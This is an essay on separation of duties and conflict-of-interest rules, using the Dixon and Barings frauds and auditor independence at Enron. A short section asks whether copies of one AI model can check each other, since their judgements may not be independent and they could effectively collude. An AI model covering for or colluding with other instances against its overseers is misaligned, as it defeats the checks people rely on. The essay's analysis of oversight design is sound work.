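# Separation of duties and conflict-of-interest rules in the professions, and what happens when one AI system holds several roles

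## What makes two roles incompatible

Separation of duties means dividing a task among several people so that no one person can both commit a wrong and conceal it. Most professions also have conflict-of-interest rules, which keep people with a stake in the answer from making a judgement that others rely on. An auditor may not keep the books she audits, and in some countries a doctor may not sell the drugs he prescribes. Each of these rules separates two roles that are safe only when different people hold them.

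### One purchase, from request to payment

Suppose a town's water department needs a new pump. A manager approves the request. A purchasing officer chooses a supplier and issues an order. A storekeeper receives the pump and signs for it. An accounts clerk compares the order, the delivery record and the supplier's bill, enters the debt in the ledger and prepares the payment. A senior official releases the money. At the end of the month, someone who did none of these tasks compares the bank statement with the ledger.

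Accountants sort these steps into four functions. Authorisation is the decision to let the transaction go ahead. Custody is control of the money or goods. Recording is entering the transaction in the books, and reconciliation is checking the books against outside evidence, such as a bank statement or a stock count. The Washington State Auditor's *Segregation of Duties* (2019), a handbook for local governments, uses these four. The University of Missouri System calls reconciliation "verification" and adds review by a manager, while the US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Internal Control Standards* (revised 2025) lists only authority, custody and accounting.

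An employee who holds all four functions could steal in several ways. The simplest doesn't require a pump. She enters an invented supplier in the payment system with her own bank account, approves an order, records a delivery that never happened and pays herself. The bank statement will match the ledger, because the money did go to the supplier the ledger names. Only the storekeeper could report that no pump arrived, but she does that job too. She could also order a real pump, sign for it and sell it. Or she could wire the town's money to herself without any paperwork and count on being the only person who reads the bank statement.

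These thefts depend on different combinations of duties. If someone else takes delivery, she will find it hard to keep up the pretence of an invented supplier, and she never gets hold of the real pump. If someone else reconciles the account, they will find the wire transfer as a payment with no matching entry. Two roles are incompatible when it is unsafe for one person to hold both because one exists to check or oppose the other. In bookkeeping, this usually means that one role can do the damage and the other produces the evidence of it.

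Dividing the functions does not make theft impossible. In the Washington State Auditor's model office, an employee called Robert carries customers' cash to the bank and could steal it on the way. But he cannot alter the ledger, and a colleague checks each day's deposit, so the loss would show. A third employee, Angela, may both adjust the accounting records and reconcile the bank account. The scheme can allow this, though it looks like a breach, because she never handles customers' payments, so she could enter wrong figures in the books but has no cash within reach to steal.

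Some combinations of roles are much worse than others, and small offices have to choose among them. The University of Missouri System would like a different employee to perform each function, but where a department is too small for that, it says nobody should perform more than two. Yet its table of acceptable arrangements includes one in which a single employee authorises, records and verifies, overseen only by a manager. The university asks that manager to review the work often and in detail. This is a safeguard, but a less reliable one than separating the functions, because it depends on a busy manager continuing to check.

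### Dividing an act and protecting a judgement

A conflict of interest exists when a second interest or loyalty could bias a judgement that someone else relies on. In the pump example, a conflict could exist even if a different person handled each function, for instance if the purchasing officer's brother owned the winning supplier. The town might then buy the wrong pump even though every record agreed, the pump arrived and nobody stole anything.

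Separation of duties can do little about this because it divides power over an act. A conflict-of-interest rule protects a judgement, and judgements are hard to divide. Somebody has to decide which pump is best, and splitting the paperwork that follows among several people does not make that decision sounder.

The exact definition of a conflict of interest is disputed. In the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a committee of the US Institute of Medicine defines it as circumstances that create a risk that a "secondary interest", such as money or the wish to help a friend, will unduly influence a judgement about a "primary interest", such as a patient's welfare. In *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, the legal scholar Marc Rodwin prefers the older legal usage. He says a conflict exists when someone has a duty to serve a party or perform a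 role, and also has incentives or competing loyalties that encourage a breach of that duty. He worries that the newer wording has led other writers to treat every source of bias, including a scientist's attachment to a theory, as a conflict.

Rodwin seems right that the two things need separate names, if only because they call for different remedies. An official can sell the shares that give her a conflict, but she has no similar way to get rid of a blind spot. His version also covers a case that the committee's fits awkwardly, in which a person has two duties and no private gain from either. A doctor who enrols her own patient in a drug trial owes care to the patient and valid results to the study. Rodwin calls this a conflict of interest of the divided-loyalty kind. The committee uses "conflict of obligation" for a clash between two primary interests where neither clearly comes first.

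Both sides agree that a conflict is a fact about someone's position, which exists whether or not the person ever gives in to it, so having one is not misconduct. Professionals often find this insulting and ask to be judged on their actual decisions instead. The National Academies committee gives several reasons not to do that. Outsiders can rarely infer motives reliably from a run of small decisions, and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. Patients and readers of research mostly cannot judge the decisions either, and the experts who can may be able to do so only after the harm has happened. Many decisions are also close calls, with a plausible reason for every option, so a biased judgement leaves no evidence. A rule about positions avoids these problems, but it sometimes restrains a person who would have behaved well.

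Both kinds of rule differ from having two people do the same work. If the town hires a second employee and gives her all four functions as well, either employee can cover for the other during an illness, but the town now has two people who could rob it unaided. Separation of duties need not repeat any work. Atlantic Cape Community College's *Segregation of Duties* requires a three-way match between the purchase order, the record of receipt and the payment voucher before the college pays a bill, and separate staff handle purchasing, receiving and payment. This protects the college because the records have to match and no one person controls all three.

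### Four protections

Rules that keep roles apart can do four quite different things.

- They can create the need for an accomplice. At a fair, one person sells tickets and another collects them at the gate. A seller who wants to pocket the cash and wave people through now has to win over the collector. The Washington State Auditor advises local governments against ticketless events for this reason.
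- They can remove a motive. A house buyer does better with a surveyor who earns the same fee whatever the report says than with one who gets a bonus when the sale goes through.
- They can supply an independent second look. The author of a letter tends to read what she meant to write, and a friend who has never seen it reads what is on the page. Nobody here is dishonest, and the friend is useful only in so far as he does not make the same mistakes.
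- They can keep loyalties and confidences apart. An estate agent who knows the lowest price a seller would accept should not also bargain for the buyer. If she uses the figure she betrays the seller, and if she keeps it to herself she fails the buyer, so good character does not get her out of the difficulty. Lawyers with two opposed clients face the same problem.

A given rule may supply only one or two of these. The surveyor's flat fee removes a reason to slant the report but doesn't prevent carelessness. The proofreader catches slips but wouldn't stop a deceitful author who had persuaded him to help. The energy company Enron had outside auditors who provided a kind of second look, but their firm also earned consulting fees from Enron, which left it a motive to be lenient.

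One arrangement can provide several protections at once, which makes it easy to lose track of which one is preventing a given problem. When an employee with no access to cash checks the day's deposits, a thief needs her help, and she may also notice honest errors that others missed. The Washington State Auditor points out that she can also report a missing deposit without falling under suspicion herself. A checker who also handled the money would have a reason to keep quiet about any shortfall, even one she had not caused.

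Collusion also limits the first protection. The University of Northern Iowa's *Segregation of Duties (SOD)* aims for no employee "or group of employees" to be able both to commit a fraud and to hide it in the normal course of their duties. But GAO accepts that separation cannot absolutely prevent managers from overriding controls, because two or more employees can always collude. Needing an accomplice makes fraud harder and riskier, and how much harder depends on who the potential accomplice is.

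### The remedies

A rule-maker who finds that two roles are incompatible can prohibit the combination, divide the roles between people or between organisations, rotate the people who hold them, require disclosure, or require the conflicted person to refuse to act.

Prohibition is the bluntest response to a conflict of interest. Fiduciary law, which governs people whom others entrust with property or power, often forbids them to enter a conflicted position, and Rodwin notes that it usually requires someone who has drifted into one to stop the activity that caused it. But a ban can do harm. Some securities firms, for example, both trade on their own account and act as brokers for customers, which keeps open a market that would otherwise close. Rodwin says the law makes exceptions when a ban would destroy something particularly valuable and when the people at risk can take adequate measures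 to protect themselves. The conflicted party then has to disclose everything and obtain consent.

Bookkeepers usually separate duties by giving them to different people, but this requires enough staff. The Washington State Auditor wrote its handbook partly for governments with fewer than ten or twenty employees, where the person who takes in the cash may also be the only one available to balance the account. It suggests that these governments divide roles between organisations, such as by having a payroll company run the payroll, having a contracted accountant reconcile the bank account, or arranging for two neighbouring towns to oversee each other's books. Larger organisations also have a reason to use outsiders, because two employees who divide a transaction can still share an employer who would prefer a particular answer. This is why a company's own accounts department cannot serve as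 its external auditor.

Rotation makes fraud harder to conceal. In a scheme that accountants call lapping, a clerk steals customer A's payment, covers the gap with customer B's, then needs customer C's to cover B's, and so on. The clerk has to be at work to keep this going, so a fortnight's absence, with a colleague doing the job, is often enough to expose it. The Washington State Auditor therefore recommends compulsory annual leave for finance staff and a clear rule that nobody will hold their work for them while they are away. It also lists unexplained reluctance to take a holiday as a warning sign. Rotation doesn't remove a motive that comes with the job, because the next person to hold the job will have the same motive.

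Disclosure is easy and popular, but it protects clients less than it seems to. A client who knows about an interest can leave, object or watch more closely, but the interest remains, and the burden of guarding against it shifts to someone who usually knows less. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, warns in its 2003 *Guidelines for Managing Conflict of Interest in the Public Service* that declaring a private interest does not by itself resolve a conflict. The guidelines ask officials to dispose of the interest or restrict its operation, and to abstain from the decision where that is not feasible. Abstaining, which lawyers call recusal, suits an occasional conflict like the one involving the purchasing officer's brother, but an official who had to step aside every week would need a different job.

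The remedies listed by the OECD (2026) include disposal of the interest, recusal, reassignment of duties, restricted access to information, limits on employment after leaving office and, last, resignation. The OECD also reports a worldwide gap of 43 percentage points between the regulation of conflicts of interest and practice, so a rule's existence is poor evidence that people follow it.

### Models, instances and agents

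All these remedies assume that different roles can go to different people. With AI systems, it is less clear what counts as a different party. A model is a trained AI system, in essence a large set of numbers fixed by training. An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own task, instructions and documents. An agent is an instance that can act through tools, such as by sending an email, changing a ledger entry or releasing a payment. A company can run thousands of instances of one model at once and give each different information and permissions. In that respect they resemble employees in separate offices, but they all run on the same numbers, so they share whatever knowledge, habits and blind spots training produced.

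The law has never treated separate boxes on an organisation chart as sufficient, so having one AI instance keep the books and another audit them may not be enough. Rodwin explains that the law typically attributes a close relative's financial interest to the official herself, on the view that family are an extension of the person. Copies of a model have no family or salary, and they are more alike than any two relatives. It is not clear in advance whether that makes them better or worse at holding incompatible roles, and the answer could well differ for each of the four protections. Which of them remain if one AI model does both the bookkeeping and the audit, or both drafts and screens a prescription?

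## Splitting a transaction so that fraud needs an accomplice

An employee who wants to steal from her employer has to take the money and then hide the theft. Hiding it is usually harder and can take years, even if taking the money took only a minute. Missing money leaves traces in records that other people keep, such as the bank's statement, a supplier's reminder letter or the next stock count, and all of them have to fit her story for as long as she wants to stay out of trouble. An employer can't easily stop the people who handle money from ever taking any, but it can make sure that they don't also control the records.

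### Which duties to keep apart

Someone who pays out money and also reads the bank statement can rob a town unaided, as in the pump example. A cashier who also keeps the customers' ledger can do something similar. She can pocket a $200 payment and write off the debt as uncollectable, and the customer won't complain, because he never gets another bill. Other pairs are dangerous for related reasons:

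- Authorisation and custody: a shop manager who approves refunds and also holds the till can refund goods that nobody returned, and keep the cash.
- Authorisation and recording: an employee with no money within reach can still approve a friend's firm as a supplier and enter its bills for work it never did.

### Dixon, Illinois

Dixon is a city of about 16,000 people. Rita Crundwell joined its finance department in 1970, while still at school, and from 1983 until her arrest in 2012 she handled all of the city's finances, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Pleads Guilty to Federal Fraud Charge* (2012). She moved money between the city's accounts, wrote its cheques and supplied the paperwork behind them. She also picked up the city's mail, which included the bank statements.

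In December 1990 Crundwell opened a bank account in the city's name that she alone controlled. She called it RSCDA, short for Reserve Sewer Capital Development Account, though the city had no such account. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years* describes her transfers on 8 September 2009. She wrote cheques for $150,000 and $200,000 on two city accounts and paid both into a third, the Capital Development Fund. She then wrote a cheque for $350,000 on that fund, payable to "Treasurer", and deposited it in the secret account. To explain the payment she forged an invoice from the State of Illinois for a sewer project. The same day she moved $225,000 from the secret account to her horse business to cover a cheque she had written for a quarter horse.

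She needed only a few cheques to take the money, but hiding the theft took far more work. To satisfy the city's auditors, she forged 159 state invoices by the Justice Department's count, or more than 179 according to Shaw Local (2013), a local news outlet. Shaw Local reports that the forgeries lacked the state transportation department's emblem, so an auditor who had compared one with a genuine invoice might have caught her. In budget meetings she blamed the city's shortage of money on the economy and late payments from the state. When she went away, she had a relative or a colleague collect the mail and set hers aside, including the statements for the secret account.

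Crundwell took $181,000 in 1991 and $5.8 million in 2008, the most in any year. In total, she took $53,740,394, or about $3,400 for every resident, while her salary was about $80,000. In 2011 she took twelve weeks of unpaid leave on top of her four paid weeks. The employee who stood in for her asked for all of the city's bank statements and found an account she didn't recognize. She showed it to the mayor, who had never heard of it either and went to the authorities. In February 2013 a judge sentenced Crundwell to 19 years and 7 months in prison. By then the US Marshals had raised more than $12 million by selling around 400 horses and other property.

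Finding this fraud took no special skill. It lasted two decades because the auditors worked from documents Crundwell had made, and she got to the bank's own documents before anyone else did.

### Barings

Trading firms divide their work between a front office, which makes trades, and a back office, which confirms, records and settles them. The back office is supposed to know what the traders really did. Nick Leeson ran both offices at the Singapore futures business of Barings, a London merchant bank.

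Leeson arrived in 1992 as general manager and head trader. Barings allowed him to exploit small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges by holding opposite positions on the two, so that a general rise or fall in the market would make little difference. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), he instead bet on the direction of Japanese share and bond prices and sold options that exposed the bank to unlimited losses if share prices moved sharply.

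Because he ran the back office, he could change the number and details of the trades it recorded and put the losses in secret accounts, including one numbered 88888. According to a report quoted in The Independent, he gave his staff standing instructions to shred one copy of that account's paperwork and hand him the other. The report says he also fed false information into the Singapore exchange's accounting system and gave false information to the external auditors.

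Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told Parliament that the hidden losses passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994 (Hansard, 1995). By 27 February 1995 they had reached £827 million, and closing the remaining positions brought the total to £927 million. The whole Barings group had recorded capital of about £350 million, and its draft accounts for 1994 showed a profit of £102 million. The Reserve Bank of Australia thinks Barings might have survived if someone had discovered the true loss at the end of 1994, so the last two months of concealment may well have caused its collapse.

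Some of the evidence was outside Leeson's control, but the people who had it didn't use it. Barings in London sent most of the money to cover the losses without independently checking the requests or trying to match them to known trades. Managers there believed that much of it was going to clients, and they didn't ask why they were apparently lending more than £300 million to clients who had put up only about £31 million in collateral. In August 1994 the bank's internal auditors reviewed the Singapore business and recommended that Leeson give up the back office, but Barings didn't make the change. The external auditor in Singapore judged the controls there satisfactory, which Clarke found hard to reconcile with the lack of any separation of duties.

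A Barings manager named Hawes visited Singapore on 6 February 1995 because he was worried about an account that wouldn't reconcile. Around the same time, the head of the Singapore office accepted that somebody else should take over settlements. Less than three weeks later, Barings was in administration. A Singapore court sentenced Leeson to six and a half years in prison, of which he served four, according to Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank*.

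The joined offices were only one cause of the collapse. The official inquiry, the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), also blamed muddled reporting lines, under which nobody in practice took responsibility for Leeson, and managers who never questioned large profits from supposedly low-risk trading. But those failures would have mattered less if an independent back office had reported his real positions every day.

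Colleagues sorted Crundwell's mail and clerks shredded Leeson's records, but these helpers may not have known they were part of a fraud. The Barings inquiry could not establish whether Leeson acted alone. The number of people who handle a transaction is therefore a poor measure of how well it is protected. A clerk who takes orders from a trader offers little protection against that trader. The second person is an effective check only if she has her own access to the evidence and doesn't report to the person she is checking.

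### Making the rule exact enough for a computer

In a paper office, separation of duties works only if employees refuse to process forms with the wrong signatures. A computer can reject invalid transactions every time, but someone must first define exactly which transactions are invalid.

In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave the idea a general form called separation of privilege. Under this principle, a system should require two keys instead of one where feasible. Different people can then hold the keys, so no single mistake or betrayal is enough to open the lock.

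In their 1987 model of commercial integrity, David Clark and David Wilson proposed what the keys should be in a business. They treated protecting business records as a different problem from the military one of keeping secrets. In their model, users can change the records only by running approved programs, each of which takes the books from one correct state to another, and the system controls who may run which program. To lower an account balance, for example, a clerk has to run the program that issues a cheque and debits the account at the same time. The business can then separate duties by letting different people run different programs.

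A transaction can be split between people by a static rule or a dynamic one. *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (Sandhu, 1990) describes a cheque office where a clerk prepares a voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a second clerk issues the cheque. Suppose the office has two clerks, Tom and Harry. A static rule fixes each clerk's job in advance, so Tom only prepares vouchers and Harry only issues cheques. A dynamic rule lets either clerk do either job, as long as nobody does both for the same voucher.

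| Voucher | Who prepares it | Who approves it | Who issues the cheque | Static rule | Dynamic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tom | Dick | Harry | Allows | Allows |
| 2 | Harry | Dick | Tom | Refuses | Allows |
| 3 | Tom | Dick | Tom | Refuses | Refuses |

The static rule is easy to enforce, because an administrator sets the permissions once. But when Harry is ill, no cheques go out. The dynamic rule copes better with absences, but the computer has to record who did what to each voucher. In Sandhu's solution, each voucher carries its own history. The history starts as a list of steps and the role each one needs, and as people complete the steps, their names replace the roles. If Tom tries to issue a cheque on a voucher he prepared, the system finds his name already there and rejects the attempt.

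This works for vouchers because each one goes through about a dozen steps at most. An account may receive hundreds of entries, and requiring a different person for each would bring a firm with a few dozen clerks to a halt. Sandhu therefore lets accounts change only as a side effect of a step on a voucher, where the system can enforce the separation. He also wants some rules to apply across records, for example that if Dick opened an account, he shouldn't approve cheques drawn on it.

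Clark and Wilson thought dynamic separation was very difficult, and that an official standard for computer integrity should make it optional at most. Sandhu disagreed, and I think the evidence favours him. Nash and Poland describe a commercial product, already widely used for financial transactions, that enforced a sensible separation policy but did not meet Clark and Wilson's rules.

Modern systems often use role-based access control, in which administrators attach permissions to roles and assign people to those roles. Static separation of duties bars anyone from holding two incompatible roles. The usual dynamic version lets someone hold both but not use both in one login session. This is weaker than Sandhu's rule, because Tom could prepare a voucher, log out, and log back in to issue the cheque.

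Some of the flexibility that offices want weakens the check. Sandhu lets a supervisor prepare a voucher when a clerk is absent, but that supervisor then can't approve it. If no other supervisor is around, Sandhu would let him ask a clerk to take responsibility for the preparation, without redoing the work, so that the supervisor can approve it. This seems like a bad trade, because the clerk is vouching for something his own boss did, at his boss's request, which is close to what went wrong in Singapore.

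Sandhu also considered software that makes the decisions itself, for instance by checking that a supplier has delivered and then approving the payment. Sandhu thought duties should then be separated among the people who write and maintain the software. There should still be three programs, one for each step, and no single programmer should be able to change them all. Others had argued that splitting the steps was now pointless, and that one program could do all three as long as its programmer wasn't the person running it.

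The US National Institute of Standards and Technology includes the rule in its catalogue of security controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). Under control AC-5, whose wording appears in Open Security Architecture's *AC-05 Separation of Duties*, an organisation identifies and documents the duties that need separating and sets access permissions to match. The organisation chooses those duties, but the guidance specifies that staff who administer access controls should not also administer the audit functions. Someone who could do both could give herself any permission and then remove the evidence, so the other divisions in the system would offer little protection.

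### When the second person agrees

Splitting a transaction does not prevent fraud if enough of the people involved agree to cheat. The approach assumes, as the Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* states, that malicious collusion between two or more people is "much less likely" than one person misbehaving alone.

Suppose that one employee in ten would join a fraud if a colleague asked. A thief who needs one particular colleague has a 10% chance of getting help, and a thief who needs two has a 1% chance. Each colleague she asks may also report her. But multiplying the chances is valid only if the colleagues decide independently, and friends or members of one team may not. Copies of one AI model are a more extreme case. The calculation also assumes that the thief can't choose whom to ask. Under a static rule, Tom has to persuade Harry. In a larger office with a dynamic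 rule, he could take his voucher to whichever clerk he thought most likely to agree, unless the system assigned the clerk for him.

It also matters how much it would take to bribe the colleague. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) analyses side payments between a supervisor and the person supervised. Suppose a supplier delivers $10,000 less in goods than it bills for and needs a storekeeper to sign for the full amount. The supplier would pay up to $10,000 for that signature. An employer that relies on money alone to keep the storekeeper honest has to make reporting the shortfall worth at least as much to her as the best bribe on offer. In practice that may be less than $10,000, because a bribe is risky to take and neither side can go to court if the other breaks the deal. The employer can therefore pay more for honest reports, reduce the amount at stake in each transaction,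 or make bribes harder to arrange, for instance by changing who checks whom before the two parties come to trust each other.

The best-known figures on how often people collude come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for.

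| Number of perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

We can't infer from this sample how common collusion is in general, so the fact that almost half of the cases involved more than one person is weaker evidence against the Missouri assumption than it first appears. ACFE asked each investigator for the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and frauds with several perpetrators tend to be larger, so the sample probably contains too many of them. The sample also leaves out undiscovered frauds, which biases it in the other direction if groups are better at avoiding discovery. More importantly, the figures leave out people who would have stolen alone but gave up because they needed a partner. Separation of duties could be deterring many solo frauds, which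 would raise the share of the remaining frauds that involve collusion.

Corruption featured in 45% of ACFE's cases. It includes bribes and kickbacks, which usually take two people. When perpetrators had partners, these were often outsiders: 48% were other employees, 29% were vendors and 11% were customers. Dividing duties inside an organisation does less to stop a corrupt vendor, particularly if the vendor needs only one friendly employee who can choose suppliers.

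ACFE suggests that groups cause larger losses partly because they can get around controls together. That is plausible, but large frauds may also need more people, or group frauds may more often involve senior people. The median loss was $475,000 when the perpetrator was an owner or executive and $50,000 when it was an ordinary employee. Groups also have to share what they take. Two thieves who split $125,000 evenly get $62,500 each, hardly more than the median for someone working alone. This comparison is rough because the frauds differ in other ways, but it doesn't suggest that a thief gains much by taking on one partner.

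A manager who can order a subordinate to skip a step can get around the rule without offering anyone a share of the proceeds. ACFE's investigators named a lack of internal controls as the main weakness in a third of cases, and the override of existing controls in another 19%.

Still, involving more people helps even if none of them is a formal checker. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds in ACFE's sample, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Each person who handles part of a transaction might notice something wrong and say so. They might also miss it, which is a problem even when everybody is honest.

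### Offices with too few people

An office with one bookkeeper can't divide her job in four. Small organisations also tend to lack the controls that might compensate. The table shows how common some of these controls were among the victims in ACFE's cases.

| Control | Fewer than 100 employees | 100 or more |
|---|---|---|
| External audit of the accounts | 51% | 91% |
| Management review | 41% | 79% |
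| Hotline for reports | 24% | 85% |
| Monitoring of data for signs of fraud | 17% | 58% |
| Surprise audits | 16% | 52% |
| Job rotation or compulsory holidays | 8% | 32% |

The smallest organisations had the highest median loss of any size group, at $126,000. The medians for the other groups were close, at $100,000 to $123,000, but a loss of that size hurts a firm of twenty people much more than a firm of ten thousand.

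Most of these controls don't need extra staff in the finance office. Across organisations of all sizes, ACFE found that median losses were 50% lower in those with surprise audits and 53% lower in those with data monitoring. These figures probably overstate the controls' effect, because organisations that use surprise audits are likely to be more careful in other ways too. Compulsory leave costs little, and the Dixon case shows how it can help, though Crundwell chose to take her leave and the city was lucky in who stood in for her. Frauds by people who refused to take holidays or were unwilling to share their duties lasted a median of at least 18 months, compared with 12 months for the whole sample.

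Bringing in an outside accountant or a neighbouring town, as the Washington State Auditor suggests, helps only if the outsider gets evidence that the bookkeeper hasn't handled first. Dixon's auditors were outsiders, and Crundwell gave them forged invoices. For a very small organisation, the most useful step may be to have the bank send its statements straight to an owner or board member who can't make payments, along with a list of every account in the organisation's name. The list is needed because a secret account won't appear on the statements for known ones. To find Crundwell's secret account on such a list, Dixon's mayor would have had to notice one unfamiliar name.

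## Auditor independence before and after Enron

Dixon's auditors approved false accounts because Crundwell fooled them. Auditors can also approve accounts they know are false, and separation of duties does little to prevent that. They already work for a different firm from the client and need nobody's permission to object, but the danger is that they may have reasons to keep quiet.

An external auditor examines a company's accounts and gives a public opinion on whether they present its finances fairly. Investors and lenders rely on that opinion, but the company pays for it and can hire another firm the next year. If an audit brings in $1 million a year, including $200,000 in profit, and the audit firm expects to keep the client for ten years, losing the client over a disagreement would cost the firm about $2 million in profit. If the firm also sells the client $3 million of consulting a year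 at the same margin, the loss would be about $8 million. Approving bad accounts can cost the firm more in lawsuits and lost reputation, but only if someone discovers the problem, which may happen after the partner who signed the opinion has retired.

An auditor is independent when they have no ties that could bias their judgement. Accountants distinguish independence in fact, which is the auditor's state of mind, from independence in appearance, which is how their position looks to a reasonable outsider. Regulators mostly write rules about appearance because they can't inspect a state of mind.

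### Finding an error and reporting it

In *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981), the economist Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality as the probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting and report it. This is the product of two factors:

chance of finding the breach × chance of reporting it, once found

Skill, effort and access to the company mostly determine whether auditors find a misstatement, and independence determines whether they report it. Suppose 100 companies each have a serious misstatement in their accounts. Their auditors find 80 of the misstatements and report 90% of those, so investors learn of 72. If the auditors then start selling these companies a lot of consulting and report only half of what they find, they still find 80 misstatements, but investors learn of only 40.

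An investor would struggle to notice the change, because the auditors work the same hours and a clean opinion reads the same whether they found no problems or found some and didn't report them.

DeAngelo used the definition to argue that large audit firms should be more trustworthy, because a firm with thousands of clients has little to gain by giving in to one of them and could lose the rest if the public found out. Enron is hard to reconcile with that argument, since its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the largest firms in the world.

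### Consulting, and the fight of 2000

Accounting firms sold advice long before the 1990s. Koh, Rajgopal and Srinivasan (2013), in *Non-Audit Services and Financial Reporting Quality*, trace the practice back to the 1910s, when auditors installed cost systems in factories. By 1969 non-audit services made up about a quarter of Arthur Andersen's business, and it was one of the largest firms. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, voiced concern about these services as early as 1957. In 1978 it began requiring companies to disclose what share of their auditor's fees came from them.

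Andersen's chairman, Harvey Kapnick, expected the SEC to go further and force the big firms to split. In 1979 he proposed to his partners that Andersen split first, and the row that followed pushed him into early retirement within weeks. The SEC dropped the disclosure rule in 1982, under the Reagan administration's deregulation policy.

Between 1993 and 1999, the largest accounting firms' revenue from consulting and similar services grew by 26% a year, while their audit revenue grew by 9%, according to the SEC. In July 2000 the SEC, under its chairman Arthur Levitt, proposed to bar auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audited, including internal auditing and the design of financial computer systems.

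The SEC worried that these services would make auditors dependent on their clients and have them review their own work. An auditor might go easy on a client who bought a lot of consulting. An auditor who designs a company's billing system and later audits the bills is also checking his own work, and he may miss his own mistakes even if he doesn't want to please anyone. In terms of the four protections, dependence gives the auditor a motive to approve, and self-review means that the second look is no longer independent.

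Arthur Andersen (2000) opposed nearly all of it in a long comment. The firm argued mainly that the bans would deprive auditors of talent, knowledge and technology. It said that auditors who work on a client's computer systems understand where the client's figures come from, and that the best specialists won't join a firm that can't sell their skills. Andersen also argued that the SEC had no real evidence of harm, and that making auditors look more independent is worthless unless they become more independent in fact. It wanted companies to disclose their dealings with auditors so that investors could judge for themselves.

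Andersen pointed out that Congress considered using government auditors in the 1930s but instead let companies pay private ones, an arrangement the firm described as "perhaps the greatest threat to appearance of auditor independence". It concluded that the law had never required complete independence, only a sensible balance of risks. But the same history can also support stricter rules. If the audit fee already gives auditors a strong reason to please the client, regulators should be more reluctant to let them earn a second fee from that client.

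The SEC backed down on much of the proposal in November 2000. It allowed auditors to keep designing financial systems under certain conditions and to do a limited share of large clients' internal auditing. It also brought back fee disclosure, which was closer to what Andersen had asked for. Several firms were leaving consulting anyway. Ernst & Young had agreed to sell its consulting business, and KPMG planned to float its own. Arthur Andersen had separated from its sister firm, Andersen Consulting, but continued to sell advice to clients including Enron.

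### Andersen at Enron

Enron moved debts and losses into partnerships, some of them run by its finance chief, Andrew Fastow. In 2000 it paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. The special committee of Enron's board that investigated the partnerships in 2002 reported that Andersen had charged $5.7 million for advice on two groups of these deals. Andersen also audited the accounts in which the deals appeared, so it was in effect reviewing its own advice.

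In at least two known episodes, Andersen's people found a problem but the firm gave in to Enron. DeAngelo's first factor, discovering problems, held up reasonably well in both cases, but the second, reporting them, failed. During the 1997 audit, Andersen's auditors identified $51 million of adjustments that would have reduced Enron's profit. Enron refused to make them, and Andersen approved the accounts on the ground that the amount was immaterial, although Enron's reported profit that year was $105 million. Later, Carl Bass, a partner in the Andersen group that ruled on difficult accounting questions, objected to Enron's treatment of some of its partnerships. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters.

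Enron announced a large loss in October 2001, then cut its past profits by nearly $600 million, and filed for bankruptcy on 2 December. Meanwhile, staff at its auditor, Andersen, shredded Enron documents. Prosecutors charged the firm with obstruction of justice in March 2002, and a jury convicted it in June. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury incorrectly, but by then Andersen's clients had left and the firm had stopped auditing.

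By DeAngelo's reasoning, Andersen should have stood up to Enron, which supplied well under 1% of its worldwide revenue. The firm as a whole lost everything by giving in. But David Duncan, a partner in Houston, ran the audit, and losing Enron would have been a disaster for him whatever it meant to partners elsewhere. A large firm is less dependent on each client, but its individual partners may be no less dependent than those of a small one.

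It is harder to say how much the consulting fees mattered. In Bush's *Independence* (2005), the audit itself accounted for an average of 36% of what 86 Fortune 500 companies paid Andersen in 2001, compared with 40% for 352 large companies with other auditors. Andersen relied more on other work, and the difference was statistically significant, but four percentage points seems too small to explain why Andersen collapsed and its rivals survived. Enron's audit fee alone was also large enough to make a partner worry about losing the client.

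### What Congress and the European Union changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. It banned auditors from selling certain services to public companies they audit:

- bookkeeping
- design of financial information systems
- valuations and fairness opinions
- actuarial work
- internal auditing
- management and human resources functions
- broking, investment advice and investment banking
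- legal services, and expert services unrelated to the audit

A new regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), may add to the list. Auditors may still sell tax advice and other permitted services if the client's audit committee, made up of directors who don't manage the company, approves in advance. The Act also made this committee responsible for choosing, paying and overseeing the auditor, which managers had often done themselves.

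The European Union adopted stricter rules in 2014, which have applied since June 2016. They cover "public-interest entities", mainly listed companies, banks and insurers.

| Rule | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Other services | Banned list; audit committee approves the rest | Banned list; fees for the rest capped at 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years |
| Rotation of partners | Lead and reviewing partners leave after five years | Key partners leave after seven years |
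| Rotation of firms | None | After ten years; countries may allow 20 with a public tender, or 24 with joint auditors |
| Moving to the client | One-year wait before an audit team member's new employer, if the job is a top finance post or chief executive, can use the old firm | Two-year wait before a key partner takes a senior post |

In 2000, Enron's non-audit fees were 108% of its audit fees, so they would have exceeded a 70% limit even if every service had been legal.

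Rotating the audit partner brings in someone with a fresh view and no friendships with the client's managers, but the new partner works for the same firm and wants to keep the same fees. Rotating the firm also limits its future fees from the client, which are the source of most of the motive to overlook misstatements. In the earlier example, an auditor in the ninth year of a ten-year limit has one more year of profit to lose rather than ten. However, a new firm has to learn the client's business from scratch. It may therefore be more willing to report misstatements but less able to find them, at least in the first year or two.

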